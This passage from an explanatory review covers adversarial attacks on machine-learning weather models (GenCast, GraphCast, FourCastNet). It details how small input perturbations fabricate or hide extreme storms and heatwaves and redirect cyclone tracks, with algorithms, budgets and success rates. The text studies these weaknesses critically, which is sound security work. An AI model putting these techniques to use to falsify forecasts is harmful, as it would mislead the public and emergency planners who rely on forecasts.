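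FourCastNet is also an old model. Pathak and colleagues trained it on single 6-hour steps and then fine-tuned it on two steps, or 12 hours, so a 24-hour attack runs through a longer rollout than any used in training. GraphCast was trained on rollouts of up to three days. Training on longer rollouts might make a model harder to mislead, or it might just give the attacker more accurate gradients, and an experiment on FourCastNet alone cannot show which. Arif and colleagues leave GraphCast and Pangu-Weather to future work. Their appendix sketches ways to shift a hurricane's path, change its strength or delay its arrival, but they tested none of them.

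## False and missing extreme events in GenCast ensembles

The attacks on FourCastNet had no firm limit on size, so they did not show whether a perturbation well below the usual analysis error could create or hide a storm. Imgrund and colleagues tested this on GenCast. They limited each perturbation to a small fraction of the background error, tested 100 locations and measured how much the forecasts changed. GenCast is a harder target than FourCastNet because a false storm in only one forecast of its ensemble would barely change the forecast probabilities.

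### How GenCast turns noise into a forecast

GenCast is a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. Developers train a diffusion model by adding random noise to real examples and teaching the network to remove it. The trained network can then produce something new by starting from pure noise and removing it a little at a time.

Price and colleagues apply this method to the change in the weather over 12 hours. If X is the current state, the next one is

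next X = X + S Z,

where Z is the change, scaled so that a typical change in each variable has size 1, and S converts it back to kelvins, metres per second and so on. Z starts as random noise with a standard deviation of 80, which swamps any weather. A network called the denoiser receives this noisy Z together with the two most recent states of the atmosphere, and estimates what Z would be without the noise. The software moves Z part of the way towards the estimate and repeats the process through 20 noise levels, from 80 down to 0.03, before removing the last of the noise.

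At the highest noise levels, Z contains almost no information, so the denoiser's estimate is close to the average of all the changes that could follow from the two input states. As the noise falls, the random values in Z determine which of those changes the forecast follows, such as whether a storm turns north or keeps heading west. At the lowest noise levels, only fine detail remains undecided. Price and colleagues usually made an ensemble from 50 forecasts with different random starts.

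GenCast predicts each 12-hour rainfall total without taking past rainfall as an input. To make it forecast false rain, an attacker therefore has to alter the input temperature, wind, humidity or pressure.

### Why the exact gradient is out of reach

GenCast calls the denoiser twice at every noise level except the last, which makes 39 calls for each 12-hour step. A two-day forecast takes four steps, or 156 calls, each through a network with 16 transformer layers. An exact gradient would have to pass back through all 156 calls. Fifty rounds of projected gradient descent would need 7,800 forward calls and as many backward ones, which Imgrund and colleagues consider impractical. Price and colleagues did not need such a gradient because they trained the denoiser on one noise level at a time.

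Randomness adds another obstacle. The gradient depends on the noise the forecast started from, so a perturbation that creates a storm with one random start may do little with the next. Suppose, for illustration, that each gradient is the sum of a part common to all random starts, of length 1, and a part of length 3 that differs every time. A perturbation that follows a single gradient has only

1 / √(1² + 3²) ≈ 0.32

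of its length along the common direction. If the attacker averages the gradients from 50 random starts, the varying part shrinks to 3/√50, or about 0.42, and the share rises to 0.92. An attack on an ensemble therefore needs many gradients, which makes the cost of each one matter even more.

### Two noise levels instead of twenty

Earlier attacks on diffusion models reduced computation by picking one noise level at random and removing all the noise from there in a single model call. Imgrund and colleagues found this unreliable for GenCast. The forecast can change much more from a high noise level than from a low one, so the gradient depends heavily on which level is picked.

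Their approximation uses two levels for each 12-hour step:

1. Draw one noise level from the upper half of the schedule (roughly 80 to 4.5) and one from the lower half (roughly 4.5 to 0.03).
2. Fill Z with random noise at the higher level.
3. Call the denoiser to bring Z down to the lower level.
4. Call it again to remove the remaining noise, and use the result as the next state.

Every gradient now reflects both the stage that sets the large-scale weather and the stage that adds detail. A two-day forecast takes eight calls instead of 156, and 50 rounds take 400 forward and 400 backward calls, about a twentieth of the computation the exact method needs. Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera (2026), in *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, reran the attack over a single 12-hour step and measured a run time of 14.1 seconds per event.

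Each round draws new noise and new levels, runs the shortened forecast, and computes the gradient for both input states. To average out some of the randomness, the attack blends this gradient with those from earlier rounds, a technique called momentum. It then takes a step and projects the perturbation back inside the budget. The basic step length falls smoothly from twice the budget to about a fiftieth of it.

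The paper also gives a correction that divides the step by (1 − β)ⁱ, where β is the momentum setting and i is the round number. With a typical β of 0.9, this would multiply the step by 10 in the first round, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. The divisor is probably a misprint for the standard 1 − βⁱ, so the public code is worth checking before repeating the experiment.

The projection treats each variable separately. If m is the mean of the perturbation over the whole grid and s its standard deviation, then

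projected d = (d − m) × min(e, s) / s.

For a budget e of 0.05, the rule takes a temperature perturbation with a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.1, subtracts 0.02 everywhere, and then halves the result. This prevents the attacker from warming or cooling the whole planet. However, a perturbation confined to 100 of the 65,160 points on this experiment's one-degree grid could still be about 25 times the budget at each of those points.

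### What a noise increase of 0.25% means

Imgrund and colleagues base their largest perturbation budget on the influence of one satellite. About 100 weather satellites supply ECMWF's assimilation system, so on average each accounts for about 1% of the total observation error. To be cautious, the researchers allow noise to increase by only 0.25%, measured against the background error, which is usually smaller than the observation error.

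This percentage is easy to misread. It describes the increase in the total noise, and independent errors add as squares. For a perturbation unrelated to the existing error, raising the total from 1 to 1.0025 takes a perturbation of size

√(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07,

or 7% of the background error. The wording in the paper could also mean that the perturbation itself is 0.25% of the background error, about 28 times smaller. Ueyama and colleagues give the budget in the original code as 0.07 in normalised units. That agrees with the larger figure, provided that the unit is the background error.

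The attack in the experiment could alter every input variable at every grid point. The abstract describes the result as a change to less than 0.1% of the measurements, but that percentage measures the increase in noise. An average satellite's share of the observation error also does not show how far false data from that satellite could shift the analysis.

### False extreme events over 100 cities

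For the main experiment, Imgrund and colleagues drew 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas and gave each a random date in 2022. They tried to make GenCast forecast extreme wind, heat or rain at each place two days after the starting state. They repeated each attack with perturbation budgets from 0.02% to 0.25% and took the median of five forecasts. GenCast's training data ended in 2018, so it included none of these dates.

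| Target | Noise increase needed for an extreme event | Same, as a share of the background error | Average effect at 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind 10 m above ground | about 0.08% | about 4% | +30.7 m/s |
| Temperature 2 m above ground | about 0.08% | about 4% | +24.6 °C |
| Rain in 12 hours | below 0.05% | below 3.2% | +221 mm |

The third column shows the noise increases converted with the square-root formula above. The budgets then run from 2% to 7% of the background error, a much narrower range than the noise increases suggest.

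The threshold for an extreme event is higher than the top 1% of measurements at each location, which is how Imgrund and colleagues describe it. They take the largest departure from normal in each year, find the 99th percentile of those yearly maxima at every grid point, and average the result over the globe. With several decades of data, that percentile is close to the largest departure on record. Ueyama and colleagues define their events in the same way and get a rainfall threshold of 0.06668. ERA5 stores rainfall in metres, so this is about 67 mm above normal in 12 hours, and the full-budget attack added more than three times as much.

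Because of the averaging, each variable has one threshold for the whole planet. A temperature departure that would be unheard of in Singapore may be ordinary in Siberia. Crossing the threshold therefore shows that the forecast changed a lot, but the change may not count as extreme in that city.

Imgrund and colleagues compare the wind result to the peak winds of a Category 1 hurricane and describe it as an average over 12 hours. The 30.7 m/s figure is slightly below the Category 1 threshold of about 33 m/s, but it measures only the increase over the original wind. It is also unlikely to be a 12-hour average, because Price and colleagues accumulated rainfall over 12 hours but sampled GenCast's other variables, including wind, at single moments.

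These results avoid a weakness of the FourCastNet experiment, in which a large temperature change in the starting state could have persisted until the next day. A perturbation of a few percent of the background error is far too small to produce 25 degrees of warming by persisting, and rainfall isn't an input, so GenCast must have amplified the perturbation.

Imgrund and colleagues do not report forecasts with random noise of the same size as the attack's perturbations, but ordinary GenCast ensembles provide a partial comparison. The starting perturbations in these ensembles represent the full uncertainty of the analysis and are perhaps ten times as large as the attack's. Yet the ensemble spread stays close to the normal forecast error, and two-day temperature forecasts are very rarely wrong by 25 degrees. The shape of the optimised perturbation must therefore matter much more than its size.

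The full-budget figures are averages over all the sites, and the paper does not give the number of sites where an attack failed. The figures are also larger than an attacker would want. If Leipzig's forecast high on a summer day were 27 °C, an extra 24.6 °C would take it above 51 °C, and any forecaster would suspect an error. The smaller budgets, which just reach the threshold, are a more realistic test. The rainfall result needs extra caution because Price and colleagues left rain out of their main evaluation of GenCast over doubts about the quality of ERA5's rainfall data.

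### Comparison with other attacks, and the effect of latitude

Imgrund and colleagues also adapted two existing attacks on diffusion models to GenCast. AdvDM (Liang and colleagues, 2023) adds perturbations to paintings so that image generators cannot imitate them. DP-Attacker (Chen, Xue and Chen, 2024) disrupts diffusion models that control robots. Like GenCast, these models generate a sequence of steps from an initial input. Both attacks use a single noise level.

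Neither of the two attacks designed for other tasks reached the extreme threshold for wind or rain within the 0.25% budget, and only DP-Attacker reached the temperature threshold. The gap between these attacks and the new one widened as the budget grew. GenCast looked much more robust under the two older attacks, and a developer who had tested it only with them might have concluded that it was safe.

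The team tested which changes mattered by removing parts of their attack on 200 of the 1,500 combinations of place, variable and budget. The figures are the effect on the forecast that remained, as a share of the full attack's effect.

| Version of the attack | Wind | Temperature | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without momentum and the shrinking step | 89.3% | 93.1% | 54.4% |
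| One noise level instead of two | 59.3% | 71.6% | 33.9% |
| Without either improvement | 56.0% | 62.9% | 18.4% |

The second noise level mattered most for every variable. Rain depended heavily on both improvements, perhaps because rainfall is patchier than temperature and its gradient varies more between random starts. The simplest version kept more than half of the effect on wind and temperature, so GenCast's sensitivity does not depend on one finely tuned algorithm.

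The attack needed significantly less noise near the equator than at higher latitudes, in the statistical sense, but even at the most resistant latitudes the noise stayed below the maximum budget. Imgrund and colleagues suspect that the grid causes this difference, because its points are closer together towards the poles. One possible mechanism is that the budget is defined by a standard deviation that gives every grid point equal weight. At 60° latitude, a region of a given area contains twice as many points as at the equator, so the same change uses about 1.4 times as much of the budget. The team suggests an evenly spaced mesh, which would remove this difference but not the underlying weakness.

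Using the same thresholds worldwide could also contribute to the trend. A rainfall total that is rare in northern Europe is more common in the tropics, where the model may need less noise to produce it. Imgrund and colleagues averaged the required noise over wind, temperature and rain, so readers cannot use the published trend to distinguish this explanation from the one based on the grid. Reporting the trend for each variable would help.

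### Hiding a cyclone, a heatwave and a hurricane's landfall

Imgrund and colleagues then tried to remove real events from the forecast. They used the 0.25% budget and perturbed GenCast's input from two and a half days before each event's peak, a lead time at which the unperturbed forecast was correct. The attack lowered a variable across a whole region, or moved a storm, instead of raising a value at one point.

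Cyclone Amphan struck India and Bangladesh in May 2020. GenCast correctly predicted that the storm would strengthen and bring heavy rain. The attack minimised rainfall in a box around the expected storm, and the rain there disappeared completely from the perturbed forecast. In the intermediate forecast states, the storm dropped its rain over the ocean and gradually weakened before it reached land, so a forecaster stepping through them would see no sudden gap in the rain.

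For the 2006 European heatwave, the team targeted only the eastern part, but the attack also removed the extreme heat from neighbouring areas and lowered forecast temperatures around the North Sea to between 5 and 10 °C, which is implausible in a heatwave. They attribute this to the attack's objective, which was to make the temperature as low as possible, and suggest that an attacker could target an ordinary summer value instead. They did not test that version, so it is unknown whether the attack can produce an inconspicuous forecast as easily as an extreme one.

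For Hurricane Katrina in 2005, the attack lowered the forecast wind near New Orleans and raised it at another point on the coast. The attack's objective included only wind, but the storm's forecast track, defined by the lowest sea-level pressure, also moved to the new landfall. GenCast apparently shifted the whole storm, including its pressure field, rather than only strengthening the wind at the new location.

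Katrina and the heatwave both fall within the years 1979 to 2018, on which Price and colleagues trained GenCast. Amphan does not. Training on an event might tie the model more closely to what really happened and make the attack harder, or it might have made the unperturbed forecast look better than it would for a new storm. Either way, only Amphan tests whether the attack can hide an event that GenCast has not seen. (The paper does not name the version of GenCast it used, so this assumes the published training period.)

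Three chosen events cannot show how often concealment works. Ueyama and colleagues tested the attack more broadly, on 219 extreme rainfall events over land in 2022 that GenCast had forecast correctly. They were studying how to prevent heavy rain, not forecast security, and used the attack as a comparison for a gentler method of their own. They kept the 50 rounds and two noise levels but perturbed only temperature and horizontal wind, at one input time instead of two. They altered a state that was itself a 12-hour GenCast forecast, then scored the rain 12 hours later in a box four degrees wide.

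The attack cut the rain in the box by 95% on average. Every grid point that had exceeded the extreme threshold dropped below it. Suppressing rain in GenCast therefore works far beyond the Amphan case, at least over 12 hours. But the team used the original attack design, so this is only partly an independent check.

The attack also changed the forecast of extreme rain outside the box. Ueyama and colleagues compared the pattern of extreme rain there with that in the unperturbed forecast, using a score on which 1 means perfect agreement. The attack scored 0.47 at the finest scale. Their own method, which steers the denoising process towards less rain instead of optimising the perturbation directly, scored at least 0.96 and still cut the rain by up to 85%. An attacker who wanted to hide one storm without noticeably changing the forecast elsewhere would therefore do badly with an objective that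 covers only the target region.

### Five forecasts compared with fifty

Imgrund and colleagues judged the fabricated events by the median of five forecasts, which crosses the threshold only if at least three of the five do. The ensemble would then give the false event a probability of at least 60%. Many users act on much lower probabilities. According to Price and colleagues, preparing for severe weather typically costs between 1% and 20% of the loss it would prevent, and it pays to prepare whenever the probability of the event exceeds that ratio. At a ratio of 5%, three forecasts out of 50 are enough to justify preparing. The median is therefore a demanding test for false alarms, and five forecasts are adequate.

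For hidden events the same reasoning works against the attacker, who has to remove the storm from nearly every forecast. Suppose the attack leaves it in 10% of them. An ensemble of five would miss the storm completely with probability

0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59,

but an ensemble of 50 would miss it with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. On average five of the 50 forecasts would still show the storm, enough to justify preparations at a ratio of 5%. The concealment results consist of maps and a track, with no count of the forecasts in which the event survived. A large ensemble with such a count is the most important missing test.

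An operational ensemble also starts each forecast from a slightly different state. The paper mentions no such differences among its five forecasts, which apparently varied only in their random noise. The attack would still work across different starting states if the effects of small perturbations add up, but it would weaken if the model's response depends strongly on the exact starting state. The attacker would then have to optimise over many starting states as well as many samples of the random noise.

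The tests used a one-degree grid, with points about 110 km apart at the equator. A hurricane's strongest winds lie within a few tens of kilometres of its centre, so this version of GenCast can't represent them properly. The quarter-degree version has about 16 times as many grid points and would need far more memory for the backward pass. Price and colleagues first trained GenCast at one degree, then adapted it to the finer grid in a short second stage. The two versions may therefore share some sensitivities, but Imgrund and colleagues did not test this.

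### Altered analyses, observations and the next forecast

In the experiment, the attacker edits the finished analysis. A real attacker could change only the observations, and assimilating false observations could produce only some patterns of error. Imgrund and colleagues argue that their perturbation budget is conservative enough to make the scenario realistic, but the budget limits only the size of the perturbation. Even a very small perturbation may have a pattern that no set of observations would create. The attack also alters two successive states independently, although in practice a change to the earlier analysis would affect the background for the later one.

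They expect this gap to close as developers build learned systems that forecast directly from observations, since an attacker could then compute gradients for the observations. Attacking such a system would be a different experiment, with its own limits on what the attacker could change. They also think the statistical corrections that weather centres apply to finished forecasts are unlikely to undo the attack, because those corrections start from the same false forecast.

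Timing is also a difficulty, because an attacker preparing the perturbation in advance would have to compute it from a forecast of the starting state, before the analysis exists. Imgrund and colleagues note this but report no comparison between perturbations computed from forecast states and from true ones. Ueyama and colleagues did not test this either, since they applied the perturbation to the same forecast state they had optimised it for.

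Forecasting centres also update their forecasts several times a day. If each new analysis moves halfway from the background to fresh, unaltered observations, and the perturbation neither grows nor shrinks in between, one-sixteenth of it would remain after four 12-hour cycles. A false storm could appear in one forecast and vanish from the next, and forecasters would treat the jump as a warning sign. The perturbation might grow between analyses, but a physics-based model produces the background in the systems GenCast relies on, and the attack was not optimised for that model.

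Imgrund and colleagues accept that an attacker would have to keep up the deception until people had acted on the forecast. They add that repetition could help the attacker, because each analysis retains some information from earlier observations and the attacker could spread the perturbation over several cycles. They tested neither possibility. Their recommendation to delay large-scale use of learned models unless the data sources are fully trusted therefore rests on a strong result for one altered analysis and on assumptions about the rest of the forecasting process.

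Google has since run GenCast operationally and published the forecasts under the name WeatherNext Gen. *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) uses those forecasts as the baseline for FGN, a newer probabilistic model. Imgrund and colleagues tested neither FGN nor ECMWF's AIFS ensemble, so their results may not apply to either. The approximation with two noise levels is necessary only because GenCast calls its denoiser 39 times per time step. If a probabilistic model needed only one call per step, an attacker could compute the gradient exactly for each random start, leaving the randomness as the only obstacle.

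## Redirecting tropical cyclone tracks in GraphCast forecasts

GraphCast makes one forecast from each starting state and uses no random noise, so an attacker can compute its gradient exactly. Redirecting a cyclone presents a different difficulty because GraphCast forecasts maps of pressure, wind and other variables, and separate software has to find the cyclones in them and join their positions into tracks. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models*, Deng, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduce Cyc-Attack, in which the attacker draws a false track and an optimiser looks for changes that make this software report it. Their example is Hurricane Irene, which hit the US East Coast in 2011. A forecast that sent Irene towards a region full of oil refineries could leave the East Coast underprepared and disrupt energy markets.

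Most of their results come from altering GraphCast's finished forecast. A smaller experiment, described further below, alters the starting state.

### How TempestExtremes finds a cyclone

TempestExtremes is an open-source program that applies rules written by experts. It first examines each forecast time separately and keeps the points that meet three conditions:

- Sea-level pressure has a local minimum, with no deeper minimum within 6 degrees.
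- Pressure rises by a set amount in every direction within 5.5 degrees.
- The layer of air between the 500 and 300 hPa pressure levels (roughly 5.5 to 9 km up) is thickest within a degree of that point, and thins by a set amount in every direction within 6.5 degrees.

Air expands as it warms, so a warmer layer is thicker. The third condition separates tropical cyclones, which have warm centres, from most storms of the middle latitudes. Its threshold is 58.8 m²/s², or 6 metres of thickness, which corresponds to a centre only about 0.4 K warmer than its surroundings. The paper gives the pressure threshold as 200 hPa, but sea-level pressure in its data spans only about 155 hPa, so the intended figure is presumably 200 Pa, or 2 hPa.

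The program then joins these points into tracks, allowing steps of up to 8 degrees and gaps of up to 24 hours. It keeps a track only if it lasts at least 54 hours and has at least ten time steps with wind of 10 m/s or more, at low elevation and within 50 degrees of the equator. With six-hour time steps, a 54-hour track has ten positions, so all of them must meet these conditions. The wind threshold is well below the roughly 17 m/s that defines a tropical storm.

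Threshold rules like these give an attacker no useful gradient, because the slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. Raising the wind from 9.9 to 10 m/s can create a track, but raising it from 8 to 9 m/s leaves the output unchanged. An attacker could instead make random changes, rerun the program and estimate a direction from the results. Deng and colleagues tried this on ten storms. After an hour and a half on one graphics processor, the search showed no clear convergence, and none of the resulting tracks matched its target.

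### Training a network to imitate the detector

They trained a neural network to imitate TempestExtremes and then computed gradients through it. They used DeepLabV3+, which was designed to label each pixel of a photograph. The network takes maps of sea-level pressure, layer thickness, wind speed and elevation at one time, and gives each grid cell a probability of containing a cyclone. Some mistakes are unavoidable because maps from a single time cannot show whether a storm will last 54 hours.

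The larger problem is that cyclone centres are rare. In the test set of 684 global maps, 578 cells contained one and about 41.7 million did not, a ratio of one to 72,000. A network that never predicted a cyclone would be right for more than 99.99% of cells.

Deng and colleagues made the target bigger by dilating the labels. A cell at distance r from a cyclone centre gets the label

Z = exp(−r² / 2σ²), up to a chosen radius,

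so the centre has a label of 1 and nearby cells have smaller values. With σ equal to one cell, for example, the label would be 0.61 one cell away and 0.14 two cells away. They also changed the training loss to

−[ (1 − P)² Z log P + P² (1 − Z) log(1 − P) ],

summed over all cells, where P is the network's probability. The squared factors reduce the weight of easy cells. An empty cell to which the network gives a probability of 0.01 gets a weight of 0.0001, while one with a probability of 0.9 gets 0.81. Without these factors, millions of easy empty cells could swamp the few that matter.

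Without dilation, the network found 99% of the cyclone cells but raised more than 400 false alarms per map, scattered over the globe. With a dilation radius of two cells, it found 81% and raised about a dozen false alarms per map. A disc of that radius covers 13 cells, so many of the remaining false alarms could be cells around real storms.

### Editing the finished forecast

In the main experiment, GraphCast runs normally and the attack then edits its output. The attack uses a form of projected gradient descent, changing each value by up to 0.01 standard deviations per round to bring the imitator's map closer to the false track. The total change to each value is capped at 10 standard deviations, but the cap has no effect because the search runs for at most 1,000 rounds and so cannot exceed it.

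The attack dilates the false track by one cell, for the same reason as in training. Larger radii gave the program more candidate points to join and produced zigzag tracks that a forecaster would notice. To keep the changes local, the attack multiplies each step by

exp(−s² / 2σ²),

where s is the distance to the nearest point of the original or false track at that time. Cells on either track get the full step and distant cells get almost none. A penalty in the loss also discourages changes far from both tracks.

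Cyc-Attack drops the factor (1 − P)² in target cells where the imitator wrongly detects a storm. If the imitator gives a probability of 0.9 to a target cell where TempestExtremes finds no storm, the factor would cut that cell's weight to 0.01, and the cell would have little effect on the attack. Dropping the factor restores its full weight.

Deng and colleagues used two datasets, one of 285 cyclones and one of ten well-known storms, including Irene, Typhoon Haiyan and Hurricane Delta. TempestExtremes found a track in only 149 of the 285 forecasts, and they discarded the rest. Each false track starts where the original does and covers the same distance at each step, but gradually turns away. A false track counts as detected if at least half of its points lie within one degree (about 111 km) of a track that TempestExtremes reports. A reported track is a false alarm if it never meets the false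 track, or meets it only at the starting point. If TempestExtremes still reports the original track after the attack, that track therefore usually counts as a false alarm.

| Method | Detection rate, 285 storms | False alarm rate, 285 storms | Detection rate, 10 storms | False alarm rate, 10 storms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc-Attack | 0.557 | 0.054 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| Cyc-Attack without dilation | 0.280 | 0.093 | 0.500 | 0.208 |
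| Cyc-Attack without distance weighting | 0.104 | 0.599 | 0.027 | 0.890 |
| ALA (from renewable energy forecasting) | 0.320 | 0.139 | 0.222 | 0.593 |
| AOWF (step schedule of the GenCast attack) | 0.298 | 0.153 | 0.100 | 0.700 |
| TAAOWPF (from wind power forecasting) | 0.104 | 0.599 | 0.021 | 0.880 |

All the methods in the table used the same imitator, so the differences come from how they changed the forecast. Distance weighting mattered most. On the larger dataset, the paper reports identical results on every measure for TAAOWPF and for Cyc-Attack without weighting, which may be a copying error. AOWF takes only the shrinking step length from the attack by Imgrund and colleagues, so its poor score is weak evidence of how that attack performs on a starting state.

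The absolute rates are harder to interpret than the ranking. Both the detection rate and the false alarm rate appear to be shares of the tracks that TempestExtremes reported after each attack, rather than shares of the targets, because the published figures fit a different denominator for each method. Cyc-Attack's rates fit 83/149 and 8/149, while ALA's fit 39/122 and 17/122. If so, a target where no storm appeared would not count as a failure, and Cyc-Attack's true success rate could be lower than 0.557. Cyc-Attack would still have hit about twice as many targets as ALA.

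Cyc-Attack also made much smaller changes on average, 0.0003 standard deviations compared with 0.046 for ALA. That average covers the whole globe, where most values hardly change. Changing one value in a thousand by 0.3 standard deviations, and leaving the rest alone, would give the same average. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that moving a track takes relatively large changes.

The attack alters the forecast after GraphCast has produced it, so it does not test GraphCast's weaknesses. The same edits would work on a forecast from a physics-based model. Someone able to rewrite the forecast file could also cut the storm out and paste it elsewhere without computing gradients. The experiment does show that the downstream program accepts an altered forecast, which matters when one organisation produces the forecast and another derives the tracks.

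### Going back to the starting state

To attack GraphCast itself, Deng and colleagues searched for a change to the two input states that would make GraphCast's new forecast resemble the edited one and make the imitator output the false track. They needed both goals because optimising only for the track removed the original storm without creating the new one, while optimising only for the edited forecast created part of the new track but left some of the old. The search therefore first removes the original track, then builds the false one, and finally refines both together.

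An earlier version of the paper reports this test for one storm, Hurricane Delta of 2020. The attack removed most of the original track and matched the first two positions of the false one. The forecast storm then drifted back towards its original end point.

The latest version extends the test to all ten storms and reports a detection rate of 0.647 and a false alarm rate of 0.235 for Cyc-Attack. ALA, adapted in the same way, had a detection rate of 0.040 and a false alarm rate of 0.640. These figures again fit different denominators, 17 tracks for Cyc-Attack and 25 for ALA. The paper shows results for false tracks that lie on average 440 km and 1,147 km from the originals, but it does not state which set the rates cover. It also names no journal or conference, so the results may not have been peer reviewed.

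The perturbations were large. Each input value could change by up to three standard deviations, or more than 30 K for temperature a few kilometres up. In some places the attack raised the 300 hPa pressure level about 770 metres above its highest position anywhere in the 285-storm data. The GenCast attack, by comparison, limited its perturbations to about 7% of the background error.

With so much freedom, the attack might simply insert a storm at the target location. In the Irene example, the largest changes were concentrated in the winds, which Deng and colleagues attribute to the need to turn ordinary conditions into a hurricane. If the perturbed starting state already contains a new or displaced vortex, GraphCast may only be carrying it forward, as any good model would. Applying TempestExtremes' single-map rules to the perturbed starting state would show whether it contains such a vortex.

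Their most informative test varies the difficulty of the target. For Hurricane Zeta, also from 2020, they first tried to remove the track from the forecast, and succeeded. They then tried to produce four false tracks at different distances from the original.

| Average distance from original track | Share of target positions matched | Target track detected |
|---|---|---|
| 755 km | 0 | No |
| 480 km | 0.4 | No |
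| 240 km | 0.4 | Yes |
| 180 km | 0.5 | Yes |

At 755 km, the original storm disappeared and no new one formed in the target region. At 480 km, the storm followed the start of the false track and then left it. This fits Delta's behaviour.

The two successes required less steering than the distances suggest. If a false track moves steadily away from the original and averages 240 km from it, the two are about 240 km apart at the halfway point. Detection requires only half the points to lie within 111 km of the false track, so the attack has to move the storm about 130 km by that point, or about 70 km for the 180 km target. For comparison, ordinary two-day forecasts of a cyclone's position are often wrong by about 100 km.

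### Which tracks GraphCast can be made to forecast

The downstream attack can produce a distant track that the starting-state attack cannot reach, because it can edit all 38 time steps independently, while GraphCast has to produce them from two input states. In the one-degree version used here, those two states hold about 11 million values and the forecast holds about 206 million. Most sequences of 38 weather maps are therefore impossible for GraphCast to produce from any input, and the edited forecast is very likely one of them. Zeta's failed targets therefore don't mean that the imitator or the edited forecast was flawed.

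However, this counting argument does not rule out the track itself. A track is only a few dozen positions, and many different forecasts could contain it. Whether the attack can make GraphCast produce one of them depends on what the model has learned about how storms move. Winds over a wide surrounding area carry a cyclone along, so redirecting it for several days usually requires changing those winds too. Cyc-Attack's distance weighting discourages this by keeping changes close to the two tracks. The weighting helps when editing a finished forecast but may hinder the attack when it has to work through GraphCast. Repeating the Zeta test with wider weights would be a simple way to check this.

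Deng and colleagues suggest that some targets may need a larger perturbation than the limit allows and that others may be out of reach for any allowed perturbation. Their results are consistent with both explanations but don't establish either, because a failed search doesn't prove that no solution exists, and a better optimiser might succeed at 480 km. Imgrund and colleagues moved Katrina's landfall in GenCast with a much smaller perturbation, but over only two and a half days, and they defined their target by wind at two places instead of a full track.

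Removing a track is easier than adding a false one, partly because of how TempestExtremes detects storms. A false track needs low pressure, a warm centre and enough wind in the right place at successive time steps. To erase a 54-hour track, the attack only has to make one of its ten positions fail these tests. Zeta's scores come in tenths, which would fit a track of that length. After such an attack, the storm could still be visible on the pressure map, slightly weaker, even though the program no longer reports it. The published scores treat this the same as a forecast in which the storm has vanished, so counting tracks is not enough to show that the attack hid a cyclone from a forecaster. Comparing central pressure and maximum wind along the original path before and after the attack would show whether the storm vanished or only weakened.

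Researchers reported in 2026 that standard adversarial attacks could control cyclone tracks in learned weather models, including a fine-tuned GraphCast, but that the storms had unrealistically blurred temperature and wind fields.

These attacks require little computing time. On one Nvidia A100 processor, training the imitator took about six hours. Each attack on a starting state then took about nine minutes, compared with two minutes for editing a finished forecast.

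## Starting states optimised to improve forecasts, and tests in other models

An attack searches for a starting state that brings the forecast close to a false target. The same search can improve a forecast if the target is the weather that actually followed. P. Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington did this with GraphCast and then fed the altered states to Pangu-Weather. They were studying the limits of forecasting, not security, but their results show how much small changes to the starting state can change a forecast and how much of the effect carries over to another model.

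### Fitting a starting state to the weather that followed

In June 2021 the Pacific Northwest of North America had one of the most extreme heatwaves on record. Vonich and Hakim (2024), in *Predictability Limit of the 2021 Pacific Northwest Heatwave*, optimised the starting state of a GraphCast forecast of the event and cut the ten-day error over the region by more than 90%. The improvement over the ordinary forecast shrank at longer lead times and reached zero after about 22 days.

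To see whether the method also works in ordinary weather, Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, repeated the search for 732 starting times, two on each day of 2020. They used the one-degree version of GraphCast and minimised the loss that its developers had trained it on,

L = average of Σ s w a (forecast − ERA5)².

The loss sums over variables and heights and averages over grid points and lead times. The factor s puts the variables on a common scale, w weights each pressure level, and a weights each grid cell by its area. The loss compares the forecast with ERA5 every six hours, or 56 times in 14 days, whereas Arif and colleagues' attack on FourCastNet compared only the final state with its target.

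Vonich and Hakim set no limit on the size of the perturbations, but the early comparisons probably kept them small, because a large change to the starting state would already count as an error six hours later. The loss does little to limit fine-grained noise, however, because GraphCast smooths much of it away in the first step. In later work they added a penalty to suppress this noise.

The gradient becomes hard to follow over long forecasts, so the search begins with a two-day forecast and extends it three days at a time. Each stage starts from the best state found so far and runs for 25 to 100 rounds. The longest searches took about four hours per starting time on one Nvidia A100 GPU.

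Every search found a starting state that improved the forecast. At ten days the squared error was 86% lower on average (range 77% to 91%), which is a drop of about 63% in the typical error before squaring. In a subset of 61 forecasts optimised over 32 days, the error at day 15 was about the same as the ordinary forecast's error at day 5. Forecasts of the height of the 500 hPa pressure level, a standard measure of the large-scale flow about 5.5 km up, stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common criterion.

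Searches beyond 14 days needed 64-bit arithmetic because the adjustments became too fine for 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. Adjustments that fine would be much smaller than the errors in any real analysis. The results for the longest forecasts therefore show what GraphCast can do with an ideal input, but provide little evidence about practical attacks.

Forecasters can't use this method in real time because it requires knowing the weather they are trying to predict, but an attacker can use it with an invented target.

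### What the changes look like

Vonich and Hakim report both the average change over all 732 states and how much the changes varied from one starting time to another.

| Variable | Average change, typical size | Variation between starting times | Largest variation at any grid point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 850 hPa (1.5 km) | 0.04 K | 0.33 K | 0.68 K |
| Eastward wind, 200 hPa (12 km) | 0.04 m/s | 0.39 m/s | 0.88 m/s |
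| Height of the 500 hPa level | 0.63 m | 5.0 m | 10.6 m |
| Specific humidity, 700 hPa (3 km) | 0.02 g/kg | 0.08 g/kg | 0.16 g/kg |

The average change moistens the air along much of the tropical rain belt, dries the subtropics on either side, and strengthens both the rising motion near the equator and the sinking motion farther out. These changes strengthen the Hadley circulation, the overturning flow between the equator and the subtropics. Other researchers have found signs, some of them in weather balloon measurements, that this circulation is too weak in ERA5.

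But adding this average pattern to ERA5 lowers the forecast error by only 1 to 2%. Nearly all of the 86% reduction comes from changes specific to each starting time. For temperature, these changes are about eight times larger than the average pattern, and their correlation from one starting time to the next fades within a day or two. The agreement with balloon measurements supports the average pattern but does not explain the specific changes.

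### Singular vectors and optimal perturbations

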